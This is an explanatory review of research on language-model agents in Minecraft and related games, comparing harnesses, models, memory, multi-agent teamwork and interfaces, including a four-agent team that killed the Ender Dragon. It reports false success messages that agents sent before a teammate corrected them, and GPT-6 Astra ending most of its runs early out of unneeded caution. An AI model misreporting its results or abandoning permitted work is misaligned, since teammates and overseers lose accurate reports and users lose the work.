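Voyager's skill library seems to save time more than it adds abilities. In the first world, agents with and without it made wooden, stone and iron tools at about the same pace. Only one of three runs with the library reached a diamond tool, and none without it did. Wang and colleagues then moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and four unfamiliar goals, among them a diamond pickaxe and a compass. With the library, it reached them in all 12 attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library, it succeeded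 in 11 of 12 and took 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, failed in all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library, so the programs are evidently useful outside Voyager. The new world had the same recipes as the old one, so the test doesn't show whether Voyager could adapt to different rules.

### Memory and a separate controller

Voyager received only text from the game. JARVIS-1 (2023) and Optimus-1 (2024) added images and a memory of past attempts, and left the movements to a trained network. In later comparisons, this network is STEVE-1, a version of VPT trained further to follow short instructions. It uses images of the screen to choose keyboard and mouse actions, so the planner can't rely on a script that finds iron automatically.

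According to *Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024), JARVIS-1 retrieves successful past runs that resemble the current situation and places them in the model's context. Optimus-1 instead keeps a graph of the game's recipes, which the model uses to plan, and a separate pool of summarized experiences, which it consults when reflecting on its progress.

*Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an agent's success depends on how the harness prompts the model. The agents had to obtain 67 different items and were given the correct recipes. Optimus-1 succeeded 43% of the time with GPT-4V, a large model, and 34% with Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small one. XENON, the paper's own agent, succeeded 79% of the time with the same small model.

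In Optimus-1, the model writes a whole plan in response to a long prompt, and the small model sometimes left out items that the prompt listed. In XENON, code works out the list of items, and the model only chooses between mining, crafting and smelting for each one. The harness reuses any choice that has worked before without querying the model again. The agent does much better even though the model contributes less. The 43% comes from an earlier publication, so Lee and colleagues' own tests cover only the comparison between the two agents with the small model.

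### Five harnesses with the same models

The agent in *MineEvolve* (2026) turns its own successes and failures into written advice. Code records the result of every subgoal in fixed fields, such as the change in the inventory, the type of failure and whether the player is stuck. The harness uses successes to derive skills, which are sequences of steps with the conditions for using them, and failures to derive remedies. If the player keeps moving around a block without collecting it, for example, a remedy may advise clearing the obstacles or taking another route.

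The harness generates a remedy only when the player makes no progress or when failures pile up, so that a single accident doesn't produce one. Failures count as piling up when $f/h \ge \eta$, where $f$ is the number of failures in the last $h$ attempts and $\eta$ is a fixed threshold. Another component rejects advice too vague to act on, such as "be more careful". When a plan runs into trouble, the model rewrites only the unfinished part.

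MineEvolve's developers tested five harnesses with five models on 70 tasks, and the table gives the success rates for four of the models. Optimus-2, a successor to Optimus-1, uses its own controller, and the other four harnesses use STEVE-1.

| Harness | GLM-4.7 | Qwen3.5-Plus | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPS | 27.9% | 29.3% | 29.7% | 31.7% |
| JARVIS-1 | 40.8% | 42.6% | 42.0% | 44.0% |
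| Optimus-1 | 45.2% | 47.4% | 46.7% | 48.9% |
| Optimus-2 | 48.1% | 49.8% | 50.5% | 51.7% |
| MineEvolve | 48.4% | 52.5% | 52.0% | 54.9% |

Changing only the harness moved the success rate by 20 to 23 points, while changing only the model moved it by three to seven. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 as with GPT-3.5. The model probably matters more in Voyager because it writes the programs that act in the game, so a better model improves everything the agent does. In these five systems the model writes subgoals for a controller, and a good subgoal is of little use if the controller can't dig to the diamonds.

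Part of MineEvolve's gain comes from the information its code collects. With Qwen3.5-Plus on the harder tasks, the success rate was 27% when the harness recorded only success or failure, 30% when the model wrote free reflections on its attempts, and 37% with the full set of fields. Some differences between similarly ranked harnesses are much smaller. With GLM-4.7, MineEvolve leads Optimus-2 by 0.4 points, which is not evidence of a real advantage.

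### Missing recipes and impossible tasks

In most of these experiments, an agent could succeed by remembering the recipes or by planning well. Plancraft separates recall from planning more cleanly by reducing Minecraft to its crafting screen, which removes combat and exploration. The model gets an inventory of useful items and distractors, and has 30 steps to make a given item by moving things between numbered slots and smelting them.

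Dagan and colleagues tested models under several conditions. In one, the model could only move and smelt. In another, it could also write down its thoughts, and in a third it could look up the exact recipe as well, including where each ingredient goes:

| Model | Move and smelt | With written thoughts | With recipes as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 26% | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% | 20% | 52% |
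| GPT-4o mini | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 6% | 22% |

Much of the failure therefore came from missing or imprecise knowledge. Even with recipes, though, Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on only 31% of the hardest tasks, which chain several recipes together. A hand-written search program solves every task, because the researchers discarded those it couldn't solve within the limit. The models tested are small and medium-sized ones from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but researchers can still use the design to tell a forgotten recipe from a failure to combine known ones.

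About one task in six was impossible because Dagan and colleagues had removed a necessary material. A model could end a task by declaring it impossible. The researchers scored these declarations with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses impossible tasks or gives up on possible ones. A model that always gave up would score about 0.29. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.45 without recipes and 0.71 with them. Without recipes, Gemma 3 27B gave up on roughly four tasks in five and scored 0.34, barely better than always giving up. An agent has to know what a goal requires to recognize that it is impossible, so this ability too depends on the recipes.

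### Changed recipes

Lee and colleagues also changed the materials that some items require, the action that produces them, or both. They did this in a text version of Minecraft where every valid command succeeds, so that clumsy movement couldn't affect the result. After 3,000 steps, they calculated the share of the 67 items for which the agent's stored recipe was exactly right.

XENON starts with recipes that Qwen2.5-VL 7B recalls, many of them wrong, and lets code correct them. If an action has failed at least two times more often than it has succeeded for an item, the harness stops suggesting it. Once mining, crafting and smelting have all failed, the harness concludes that the recipe must be wrong and tries the ingredients of items with similar names. Whenever the player obtains an item, code stores what it actually used up. The researchers also tested versions in which the model did the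 correcting, or nobody did:

| Corrects the recipes | Corrects the actions | Normal rules | Changed recipes | Changed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Code | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Code | Model | 93% | 93% | 12% |
| Code | Nobody | 84% | 84% | 12% |
| Model | Code | 57% | 30% | 57% |
| Nobody | Code | 53% | 13% | 53% |

When recipes were changed, the model's corrections did better than no corrections, 30% against 13%. When actions were changed, its corrections made no difference, even though only three actions were available and the model was told of each failure. It kept proposing actions that would have worked in the ordinary game, whereas planning requires revising choices that fail.

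The experiment was hard for the model partly because the agent learned only whether a step had succeeded. The real game often names the missing item and quantity, as it does in its messages to Voyager. The model was also small, and a current one might revise its beliefs far more readily. Lee and colleagues' result for code is impressive but less surprising, since they designed the code to handle this kind of error.

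Yu and Lu (2024) found a similar pattern in Minecraft itself with ADAM, an agent that learns recipes by experiment. ADAM carries out an action with a full set of known items, guesses which ones mattered, and then repeats the action without each of them in turn. If it can still make planks without a crafting table, for instance, it rules out the table as a requirement. When the researchers changed the route to diamonds, ADAM still obtained them, while the other agents got no further than raw iron in the allotted steps. ADAM had an advantage during its experiments, because it could start each trial with any items it had already discovered.

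*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) changed the rules of Crafter, a survival game simpler than Minecraft, so that mining stone might yield diamonds or cows might attack. Agents based on GPT-4 did worse in the altered worlds, but so did PPO and DreamerV3, which trained from scratch in each world and had no memories of the ordinary rules to mislead them. At least part of the decline therefore probably reflects the difficulty of the new worlds rather than misplaced trust in memory. An agent that wrote down the rules it inferred after each subgoal did better than the other language-model agents, which suggests that GPT-4 could learn some of the new rules when the harness told it to look for them.

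### Long plans with the rules supplied

*HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) puts all the relevant rules in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to recall them. It uses a role-playing game rather than Minecraft, but the game has the same kind of dependency chain. The model must craft an item or defeat a monster, which usually means collecting materials and making better equipment first. It writes the entire plan as one Python program and gets no feedback while the program runs. At the hardest level, a solution takes about 940 actions on average. The plan itself is shorter, with about 41 distinct milestones, because a loop can gather the same ore 50 times.

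Over 180 tasks, Grok-4 succeeded in 91.7%, GPT-5 in 83.9% and GPT-4.1 in 31.7%. The two best of these 2025 models could build long plans from unfamiliar rules without outside help. On the 20 hardest tasks, Grok-4 solved 16 and GPT-5 solved 11. Anokhin and colleagues then made the character start without the necessary crafting skills, so that the plan had to include practice, and added attractive equipment that was impossible to make. With both changes, Grok-4 solved 13 of the 20 tasks and GPT-5 solved four. The need to practise caused the drop, since adding the impossible equipment on top of it didn't lower either model's success rate.

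Most models failed more often by choosing the wrong equipment than by miscounting materials or going to the wrong place. To choose well, a model has to compare many combinations by calculating the damage in each fight. If a weapon has attack $a$, the equipment adds a bonus of $b$ percent and the monster resists $r$ percent, the damage per turn is

$$d = a\left(1 + \frac{b}{100}\right) - a\,\frac{r}{100}$$

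With an attack of 20, a bonus of 10% and a resistance of 30%, the damage is 22 − 6 = 16. The benchmark's own code finds a winning set of equipment by searching through the combinations, so a program can do this reliably too. Anokhin and colleagues did not give the models such a program.

Anokhin and colleagues tested two harnesses with several cooperating agents, using GPT-4.1 mini. At the third of the nine levels, the model alone solved 15% of tasks. A pair of agents, in which one breaks the task into steps and the other criticizes the result, solved 60%. A more elaborate team, with specialists for maps, crafting and combat, solved 10%. The researchers suspect that this team's prompts were too complicated for a small model.

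## How a team of coding agents defeated the Ender Dragon

Most Minecraft agents of 2023 and 2024, including Voyager, aimed to make diamond tools, which a player can do without leaving the starting dimension. In October 2026, Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a team of four agents had killed the Ender Dragon. *MineDojo* (2022), a collection of Minecraft tasks for AI research, had set the same goal for a player who starts barehanded in a new world.

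The team took 27 hours and 14 minutes to defeat the Ender Dragon, writing 2,783 programs and dying 605 times. It started without a skill library, a curriculum or a route, so the run shows how much planning a 2026 model can do with little help from the harness.

### One paragraph about the game

Four copies of the same general-purpose coding agent, running Gemini 4 Argon, each controlled one player (janesick, auratian, gyldenia and bulicame). Only one paragraph of their instructions was about the game. It told them to defeat the dragon from the starting point of a survival world, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and let them decide how to divide the work. The rest were general instructions to check the result of every action, build reusable tools, write down lessons and report honestly.

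Each agent played by writing short JavaScript programs for the Mineflayer library and reading the text they returned, which included new chat messages from its teammates. The agent set a time limit for each program, 60 seconds by default, and a plugin found walking routes.

The median program ran for 33.5 seconds, and 22% of the programs ended in an error. Each player had a program running only about 40% of the time. For the rest, its agent was reading, thinking or writing while the game went on, a problem that live StarCraft agents also have. The agents partly remedied this by writing a background loop that kept a player afloat in water. They could do this because a program can leave code running, and the values it stores remain available to the next program.

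The agents could search the web, but none of their programs made a network request and they never mentioned a web source in their chat, so they probably relied on information from the model's training. This evidence is indirect, because the search tool was separate from the programs.

The four players called the model about 24,000 times. They read 1.35 billion tokens, 91% of them billed at the lower price for text the system had already processed, and wrote 16 million. This cost about $520 at the model's introductory list price and would cost $1,040 at the standard price.

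### From the village to the Nether

The times show where the team lost most of its day:

| Milestone | Time since the first program |
|---|---|
| Nether portal lit | 1 h 42 min |
| Nether fortress found | 2 h 57 min |
| First ender pearls | 3 h 06 min |
| First blaze rods | 4 h 17 min |
| First Eyes of Ender | 10 h 43 min |
| End portal lit | 13 h 17 min |
| Team enters the End | 13 h 33 min |
| Last healing crystal destroyed | 26 h 34 min |
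| Dragon killed | 27 h 14 min |

Ten minutes after the start, janesick proposed in the chat how to divide the work. Within a minute auratian answered with a different plan, and gyldenia replied "Copy that!" Then gyldenia looked for food, beds and flint while bulicame dug for diamonds, janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the Nether portal. Two seconds after janesick finished the portal's frame, auratian lit it.

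This was sensible planning, since the early tasks hardly depend on one another and four players can do them at once. The agents could also agree easily because they all ran the same model. They knew the same recipes and usual route, so one agent's proposal would rarely have been new to another.

In the Nether, janesick found a fortress with blazes while the others hunted Endermen for their pearls. An Enderman hits hard and teleports toward a player who looks at it, but it is nearly three blocks tall. The agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high, so the Endermen came to them but couldn't get in. Five and a half hours into the run, a shared chest held 15 pearls. The End portal needs twelve eyes, each made from one pearl, so three were left for finding the stronghold.

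Building the shelters before provoking the Endermen fits the definition of planning used earlier, because the shelters have no use until the fight. But a shelter with a low ceiling is a well-known trick among players, so the agents may have remembered the plan rather than devised it. They still had to find the right forest, build the shelters through code and fight from inside them.

Blazes were harder, and the team took more than six hours to bring blaze powder back to the starting dimension. On one trip janesick burned to death while carrying twelve portions, and another time a fireball from a Ghast, a flying monster, destroyed a pile of dropped items. After the fireball, auratian posted a rule for the whole team, and two minutes later janesick added the cause and a fix.

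### Locating the stronghold from two throws

A thrown Eye of Ender stops after a short distance, so one throw shows the direction of the stronghold but not its distance. Two throws from different places give two lines, and the stronghold should be near where they cross.

In the eleventh hour, janesick threw an eye, recorded its position every 50 milliseconds, and calculated its direction. A few minutes later it repeated this elsewhere. Seen from above, the first throw started at $P_1 = (17.5, -164.5)$ and went in the direction $u_1 = (0.3237, -0.9461)$, where the two coordinates are $x$ and $z$ and one block is one metre. Every point on the first line has the form $P_1 + t_1 u_1$, where $t_1$ is the distance from the throw, and every point on the second has the form $P_2 + t_2 u_2$. At the crossing the two are equal. With the shorthand $a \times b = a_x b_z - a_z b_x$, the solution is

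$$t_1 = \frac{(P_2 - P_1) \times u_2}{u_1 \times u_2}$$

The agent's program solved this equation and put the crossing at $(432, -1376)$. The first line reaches a first coordinate of 432 after $(432 - 17.5)/0.3237 \approx 1{,}280.5$ metres. At that distance its second coordinate is $-164.5 - 0.9461 \times 1{,}280.5 \approx -1376$, which matches the program's answer.

The portal room was at $(463, -1406)$, 31 metres from the estimate along one axis and 30 along the other, so the estimate was off by $\sqrt{31^2 + 30^2} \approx 43$ metres. Most of the error was in distance, because the room lay about 38 metres beyond the estimate and 20 metres to the side of the first line. The measured direction was within one degree of the true one. Some of the gap may not be an error, because an eye flies toward the stronghold, a large structure, and not necessarily toward its portal room.

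The formula also shows why the two throws must come from well-separated places. The denominator $u_1 \times u_2$ is the sine of the angle between the lines, up to sign. A half-degree error in one of the directions moves that line about 11 metres sideways at this distance. This moves the crossing by the same 11 metres if the lines meet at a right angle, but by 64 metres if they meet at ten degrees.

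Minecraft players have used this method for years, and the model had surely read about it. Still, the agent carried out a plan across several programs. It made a first throw that was useful only with a second, recorded the result, walked to another place and typed the numbers from the first throw into a later program.

The team still had to carry the eyes 1.3 kilometres. On the way, auratian drowned eight metres from bulicame while carrying all twelve. Items that a dead player drops vanish after a few minutes. Both janesick and auratian sent bulicame the eyes' exact location and the minute they would disappear, and bulicame picked them up with two and a half minutes to spare. If the eyes had vanished, the team would have had to return to the Nether, where gathering the materials had taken most of the previous nine hours.

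### Eight hours before the crystals

The team spent nearly 14 hours fighting in the End, more than half of the run, and the dragon killed the players 69 times. Between attempts the agents read the dragon's internal state from the game, including a number for its current behaviour phase. They wrote rules that players should never wait on the arrival platform, should approach the dragon only while it is perched, and should leave the End if it gets stuck. Seventeen and a half hours into the run, all four players jumped into the void within six minutes to empty the End, because the game would then unload it and reset the dragon.

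About 21 hours into the run, auratian pointed out that the ten crystals on top of the obsidian pillars kept restoring the dragon to full health. It also worked out that an agent without a pickaxe could destroy them by stacking dirt beside a pillar to climb it, punching the crystal and digging back down by hand. The team broke all ten in four hours and forty minutes. The dragon died 39 minutes after the last crystal, when bulicame had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

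Ordinary guides to the game explain that the crystals heal the dragon, so the model almost certainly knew this before the run began, yet the team fought for about eight hours without acting on it. The agents may not have recalled it. After each death, the model's input described that death, and the rules the team wrote in those hours are mostly about staying alive. The programs could also read the dragon's health, and a dragon that keeps returning to full health is a strong hint that something is healing it.

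The agents may also have known about the crystals and seen no way to reach them. In that case, the crucial discovery might have been that dirt and bare hands are enough. The published messages are a selection, so they can't settle this, but searching the complete logs could, by showing whether anyone mentioned the crystals earlier.

Either way, the run suggests that a model's answers to questions don't reliably predict how an agent using it will play. A model that can explain the crystals when asked may not bring them up while it is working on another problem. The team used its knowledge of Endermen within the first few hours but its knowledge of the crystals only after dozens of deaths. Similarly, the agents in Civilization VI had written advice to check their rivals' progress but often didn't. The Minecraft team revised its plans after failures, as planning requires, but for a long time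 it fixed the causes of its deaths and not the reason the dragon stayed healthy.

Researchers could measure the effect of the delay by starting several runs from a copy of the world saved when the team entered the End, and adding one sentence about the crystals to the shared notes in half of the runs. The sentence might save up to eight hours, but the teams would still have to destroy the crystals, which took this team almost five hours.

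### What the agents did for one another

The agents exchanged 229 messages before the win, about one for every 12 programs. Much of their cooperation went through notes instead. Nineteen minutes into the run, gyldenia warned the others about a flaw in Mineflayer's crafting and explained how to avoid it. A helper function with the fix later appeared in 655 programs, and each of the four agents wrote some of them. The agents kept 42 helper functions in use, and more than half of all programs referred to one that stops code left running by an earlier program. Voyager's harness stores successful programs automatically, whereas these agents decided what to keep. Their general instructions told them to build reusable tools.

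Some of the messages were false. In one case auratian's program announced a success that had not happened. Two minutes later auratian withdrew the claim, explaining that "my previous chat was an unguarded script branch". An agent can write a chat message into a program in advance, and the program will send it even if the action before it failed. One second after burning to death, janesick reported returning with twelve portions of blaze powder, probably for a similar reason. Within three minutes gyldenia pointed out the contradiction.

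Such corrections matter because a false report can mislead a whole group. *Project Sid* (2024), a study of large groups of Minecraft agents by the company Altera, gives an invented example. Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. The part of Abby's harness that handles chat agrees, but the part that chooses actions sends her exploring, and Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. To prevent this, Altera added a central component that makes one decision and passes it to both parts. The Gemini agents had no such component, and their programs could talk and act at once. They relied on teammates to compare messages with what had happened.

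An earlier test found teamwork much harder. White, Nottingham and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborating Action by Action*, introduced MineCollab, in which two to five agents cook meals, craft items or construct buildings together. The agents have 47 ready-made tools, so that difficulties with basic actions get in the way less. These are the average scores of three models. For cooking and crafting they give the share of tasks completed, and for construction they measure how closely the building matches its blueprint:

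| Model | Cooking | Crafting | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 47% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 17% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 16% | 19% |

In cooking and crafting, success fell from as much as 90% with two agents to below 30% with five, although tasks that can run in parallel should be easier with more agents. Agents made the same dish twice, competed for the furnace or used up scarce ingredients. In construction, one agent would lay a stone floor and another would tear it up. When White and colleagues gave a recipe only to an agent that wasn't supposed to cook the dish, success dropped by more than 15%. Some agents never asked for the recipe, and others received it but couldn't follow it.

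Several things may explain why these results differ from the dragon run. The models in MineCollab are about two years older than Gemini 4 Argon. MineCollab's harness allowed conversations only between two agents at a time, while the Gemini agents' chat reached everyone and their notes remained available. MineCollab's tasks are also short, and an agent may have to share something that another needs, such as a recipe. In the dragon run, all the agents knew the same things about the game, and the team had 27 hours to recover from duplicated work or forgotten messages. So the run doesn't show that agents have overcome the problems that MineCollab measured.

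*AgentWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated online role-playing game, suggests that those problems persist. Its agent teams failed to share critical information, duplicated work and lost track of shared plans. The benchmark also scores cooperation more directly, by tracing which agents' actions contributed to the outcome. Applying that method to the complete logs of the dragon run could show how much of the agents' work depended on their teammates. The published counts can't show this because they come from matching messages against simple patterns for behaviour such as warnings and corrections.

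It also doesn't follow that roles improve a team's results. In one experiment in *Project Sid*, 30 agents with identical personalities lived in a village for 20 minutes. With a component that tracks what other agents want, they divided into farmers, miners, guards and other roles and mostly kept them. Without it, the roles were more alike and kept changing. The agents' actions also matched their roles, with farmers gathering seeds and guards building fences. The experiment measured how varied and stable the roles were, but not whether the village with more distinct roles fared better. The dragon run has no comparison run either. Running one agent alone, or four agents without chat and shared notes, would show how much the cooperation contributed.

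### The other dragon victories and the limits of this one

According to Faldor and colleagues, two community projects had also reported killing the dragon. In September 2026, a single Claude Opus 5 agent did it on Normal difficulty by calling 37 high-level Minecraft tools. The second project paired a planner with a model that selects actions. It played in Peaceful mode, where hostile monsters, which killed the Gemini players most often, hardly ever appear. It also used a fixed seed, so the game generated the same world every time. The seed came from speedrunning, in which players try to finish as fast as possible, and a known world requires much less searching.

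The Google DeepMind team therefore claims only that, as far as it knows, its victory was the first with just the standard Mineflayer library, in a world nobody had scouted, and with no other game-specific tools written by people. The Claude Opus 5 run shows that a single agent can win, and on a harder setting, although its tools did part of the work. Such tools can change a score considerably, so these victories can't be used to rank the models.

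Even without such tools, the harness gave the agents a lot of help. Besides revealing blocks behind solid rock, Mineflayer gave them the exact position of creatures and the dragon's internal state. The plugin planned routes around obstacles, which a human player does by eye. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026), an agent running GPT-6 Astra also received images of the game and could search a memory of past ones. It reached 16 of 24 milestones on the way to the dragon, compared with 12.7 for the best other memory system. That comparison supports the value of visual memory, but the difference between reaching 16 milestones and killing the dragon could come from the images, the number of players or the time allowed.

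The difficulty setting helped the Gemini team too. On Easy, monsters do less damage than on Normal or Hard, and hunger can't kill a player. The team's 27 hours are hard to compare with human times. The median human player takes 45 hours to finish the game, according to the website HowLongToBeat, and the speedrun record in a random world is under seven minutes. With four players, the team's total was about 109 player-hours, more than twice the human median.

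The agents knew the route to the dragon in advance, so the run shows little about their ability to work out what to do next. It is strong evidence that they could turn that knowledge into working code, recover from hundreds of deaths and keep to one goal for more than a day.

The winning run was the first the researchers launched, so they did not pick the best of many attempts. But a team that wins only one run in five could also win its first. Repeated runs in new worlds, which would cost about $1,000 each at the standard price, would show how often this team wins.

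## The same model with different interfaces in Minecraft

The victories over the Ender Dragon differ in too many ways to show how much the tools contributed. Measuring their contribution requires having the same model play the same tasks through several interfaces. Xie, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *LiveCraft* with each of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash.

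### Tasks and scoring

The benchmark has three kinds of task. Eight survival stages follow the usual route to the dragon, from wood and shelter (stage A) through iron, diamonds and the Nether to the dragon fight (stage H). Each stage starts in a prepared world, so an agent that can't find iron can still attempt the later stages. Stage E, for example, supplies equipment and a lit Nether portal, and gives the agent two hours to collect blaze rods and ender pearls and return. In the second kind, the mainline, the agent starts with nothing and has ten hours to kill the dragon. The third kind uses maps built by Minecraft players, such as mazes, puzzles and parkour courses. The standard set has 20 of these maps, for 29 tasks in all.

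A separate program reads the game state, such as the player's inventory and position, and records when the agent reaches checkpoints that it can't see, so an agent gets no credit for announcing a success that didn't happen. Deaths don't lower the score, but each one sends the player back to the spawn point.

The score for a stage is the share of its checkpoints that the agent reached. Playing from screenshots in real time, Claude Opus 5.5 got this average over the eight stages:

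$$\frac{1}{8}\left(\frac{9}{14}+\frac{10}{13}+\frac{2}{15}+\frac{2}{10}+\frac{2}{11}+\frac{5}{10}+0+0\right) \approx 30.3\%$$

Most of the points come from the first two stages, so a score of 30% doesn't mean it got 30% of the way to the dragon. The five checkpoints on stage F, the search for the stronghold, were for making blaze powder and making and throwing Eyes of Ender, which a player can do on the spot. No model reached a stronghold this way.

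### Six settings

Xie and colleagues combined three interfaces with two clocks. In the screenshot interface, the agent has two tools. One returns a picture of the screen. The other holds keys, turns the camera or clicks for up to 20 seconds, then returns a new picture.

The Basic tools replace the pictures with text and the keys with commands such as mining one block within reach or crafting one recipe. They report only blocks and creatures in the player's line of sight. They keep notes and a map of what the agent has seen, and they can list the materials still missing for a recipe.

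The Macro tools do much more. They reveal buried ore, and a single command can find, reach, mine and pick up a number of blocks. Other commands locate the stronghold or fight the dragon, and background routines make the player eat and dodge danger. Xie and colleagues adapted the tools from the community project that a Claude Opus 5 agent had used to kill the dragon.

In the table, the world is "running" under the real-time clock and "paused" under the turn-based one. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest overall score in every setting:

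| Interface | World while the model thinks | Stages (average score) | Stages solved | 20 maps (average score) | Mainline (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Running | 30.3 | 0 of 8 | 10.8 | 32.9 |
| Screenshots | Paused | 38.4 | 0 of 8 | 5.4 | 40.8 |
| Basic tools | Running | 51.2 | 2 of 8 | 28.4 | 48.7 |
| Basic tools | Paused | 81.0 | 5 of 8 | 31.1 | 59.2 |
| Macro tools | Running | 98.9 | 7 of 8 | 39.6 | 89.5 |
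| Macro tools | Paused | 94.1 | 6 of 8 | 40.2 | 96.1 |

A task counts as solved only if the model reaches every checkpoint, and none of the four models solved any of the 29 tasks when playing from screenshots in real time. With the Macro tools, Claude Opus 5.5 fell one checkpoint short of a perfect score on the stages. In the paused world, it also killed the dragon in the mainline, which no other run did in any setting.

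The interface affected scores more than the choice of model did. In the running world, switching from screenshots to Macro tools raised each model's stage score by 68 to 81 points, while the gap between the best and worst models using the same interface was 18 to 23 points.

### What pausing the world changes

When the agent played from screenshots and the game kept running, a call to the model took 14 to 45 seconds on average, and the player stood still during each call. In one recorded run, zombies kept attacking while it stood still until the agent had died 50 times, which ended the run.

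Pausing the world helped these agents surprisingly little. Three of the models gained four to nine points on the stages, DeepSeek lost seven, and no model solved a stage. No model solved one at half or quarter speed either. Deaths per hour of game time fell from 10.5 to 5.7 when the world paused, but that drop is uncertain because three DeepSeek runs account for 150 of the 385 deaths in the running world.

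With the Basic tools, pausing raised the stage scores of all four models by 10 to 47 points. Xie and colleagues conclude that relieving time pressure isn't enough for agents that play from screenshots. But their two-hour limit counts real time, and a paused world stands still for most of it. The paused runs covered only 3 to 19 minutes of game time, compared with 23 to 107 in the running world, so they may have been too short for a long search underground. Giving every run the same game time would make the comparison fairer.

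The effect of pausing the world depended on the type of map. On the 14 maps that allow slow decisions, such as mazes and puzzles, the four models averaged 9.6 with screenshots and 28.0 with Basic tools, and pausing did not raise the average further. On the six that need quick reactions, such as parkour and combat, no interface brought the average above 5 in the running world, and the best average in the paused world was only 11.2.

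These numbers come from one run per task and setting, so small differences may be luck. DeepSeek scored seven points lower in the paused world entirely because of stage B, where it reached three of 13 checkpoints, compared with 10 in the running world. Its scores on the other seven stages were identical. The Basic tools raised every model's stage score by 17 to 22 points in the running world, which is unlikely to be luck. All four models ran at medium reasoning effort. In a running world, more effort would bring the same trade-off that live StarCraft agents face.

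### Why better actions need better sight

The Basic tools change both what the agent sees and how it acts. To separate the two, Xie and colleagues also ran the stages with mixed interfaces, always in the paused world:

| Agent sees | Agent acts through | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | Keys and mouse | 38.4 | 15.8 | 21.0 | 21.4 |
| Screenshots and a status text | Keys and mouse | 55.8 | 22.7 | 30.7 | 23.7 |
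| Text only | Keys and mouse | 38.6 | 27.7 | 42.2 | 45.1 |
| Screenshots | Basic commands | 32.6 | 16.0 | 29.8 | 24.4 |
| Text only | Basic commands | 81.0 | 75.7 | 70.5 | 45.2 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gained almost nothing from text alone and lost six points with commands alone, but the two together more than doubled its score. Had the researchers changed only one part at a time, they might have concluded that neither mattered to this model. The interaction between the two can be written as the gain from commands with text minus the gain from commands with screenshots:

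$$(81.0 - 38.6) - (32.6 - 38.4) = 48.2$$

The same calculation gives 47.8 for GPT-6 Astra, 19.5 for DeepSeek and −2.9 for GLM. The commands therefore added little for GLM with either kind of observation.

The benefit of better action commands depends on how well the agent can observe the world, and vice versa. Suppose there is iron ore in a dark cave wall. With text, the agent reads the ore's coordinates and passes them to the mining command. With screenshots, it has to spot the ore and name a pixel on it, and if it picks the wrong pixel, the command mines the wrong block. If an agent finds the right block with probability $s$ and then mines it with probability $a$, a step succeeds with probability $s \times a$. Raising $a$ from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.45 to the probability of success when $s$ is 0.9, but only 0.1 when $s$ is 0.2.

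The combination of screenshots and commands was also awkward to use, which may explain some of the missing gain. The screenshots came from a spectator's view without the game's usual display, and the agent saw chests and furnaces as separate images.

Screenshots can also contain information that the text leaves out. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.8 with both screenshots and a short text giving its position, health, inventory and targeted block, far more than with screenshots or text alone. The other three models did better with text only.

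### Two readings of the same scores

These results may mean that the harness does the planning. GLM scored 12.8 on the stages from screenshots and 94.2 with the Macro tools, close to the 98.9 of a much stronger model. The Macro tools work out recipes and routes, and some of their commands are themselves steps in the plan. For example, they include a command called `destroy_end_crystal`, whereas the Gemini team spent hours in the End before it turned to the healing crystals. On the maps, where such routines are of little use, Claude Opus 5.5 gained only 11 points from moving from Basic to Macro tools, compared with 48 on the stages.

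The other reading is that the harness removes difficulties with seeing and controlling the game that hide the model's planning. The Basic tools don't choose the next goal or string actions together, yet with them Claude Opus 5.5 solved five stages in the paused world and none from screenshots. The model knew the same things about Minecraft both times, so the screenshot score must understate how well it can decide what to do next.

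The first reading fits the Macro tools better. The second fits the Basic tools, with reservations, because these tools do the arithmetic for recipes and remember where the agent has been, and no experiment removed these aids separately. Memory may matter a great deal. In the running world, screenshot agents earned only 3.5 points in the second half of a stage run, while agents with Basic tools earned 12.6. A language model labelled the failures, and getting lost was the most common one among screenshot agents. In one maze, an agent came within three blocks of the exit button but never pressed it.

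To test the first reading, researchers could run a program that calls the Macro tools in a fixed order, with no language model. Any points it scored would not depend on the model's planning. To test the second, they could keep the Basic tools and change some recipes, as Lee and colleagues did.

### GPT-6 Astra's early exits

GPT-6 Astra had the lowest overall score when playing from screenshots in real time, 7.3, although its bots had come first in the StarSkirmish benchmark. According to the logs, it ended 108 of its 168 runs on the stages and maps early, after a median of 15 minutes, and 63 of those scored zero. On one map it had died twice when it wrote, "I stopped rather than risk the remaining three lives," although deaths did not lower the score.

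The model scored much higher when it kept playing. In the mainline with Basic tools, it stopped after half an hour in the running world and scored 7.9. In the paused world, it used all ten hours and scored 43.4, within the range of the other models. Xie and colleagues conclude that early stopping explains its low scores.

That is convincing for the mainline but less so for the stages with screenshots. GPT-6 Astra played for 29 to 106 minutes per stage at half speed, compared with 5 to 42 minutes at full speed, yet its average rose only from 11.5 to 15.5. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.5 at half speed. The other models also earned few points late in their screenshot runs, so playing longer might not have helped much. A model may also be more likely to stop when it is doing badly, in which case the runs it continues were already going well.

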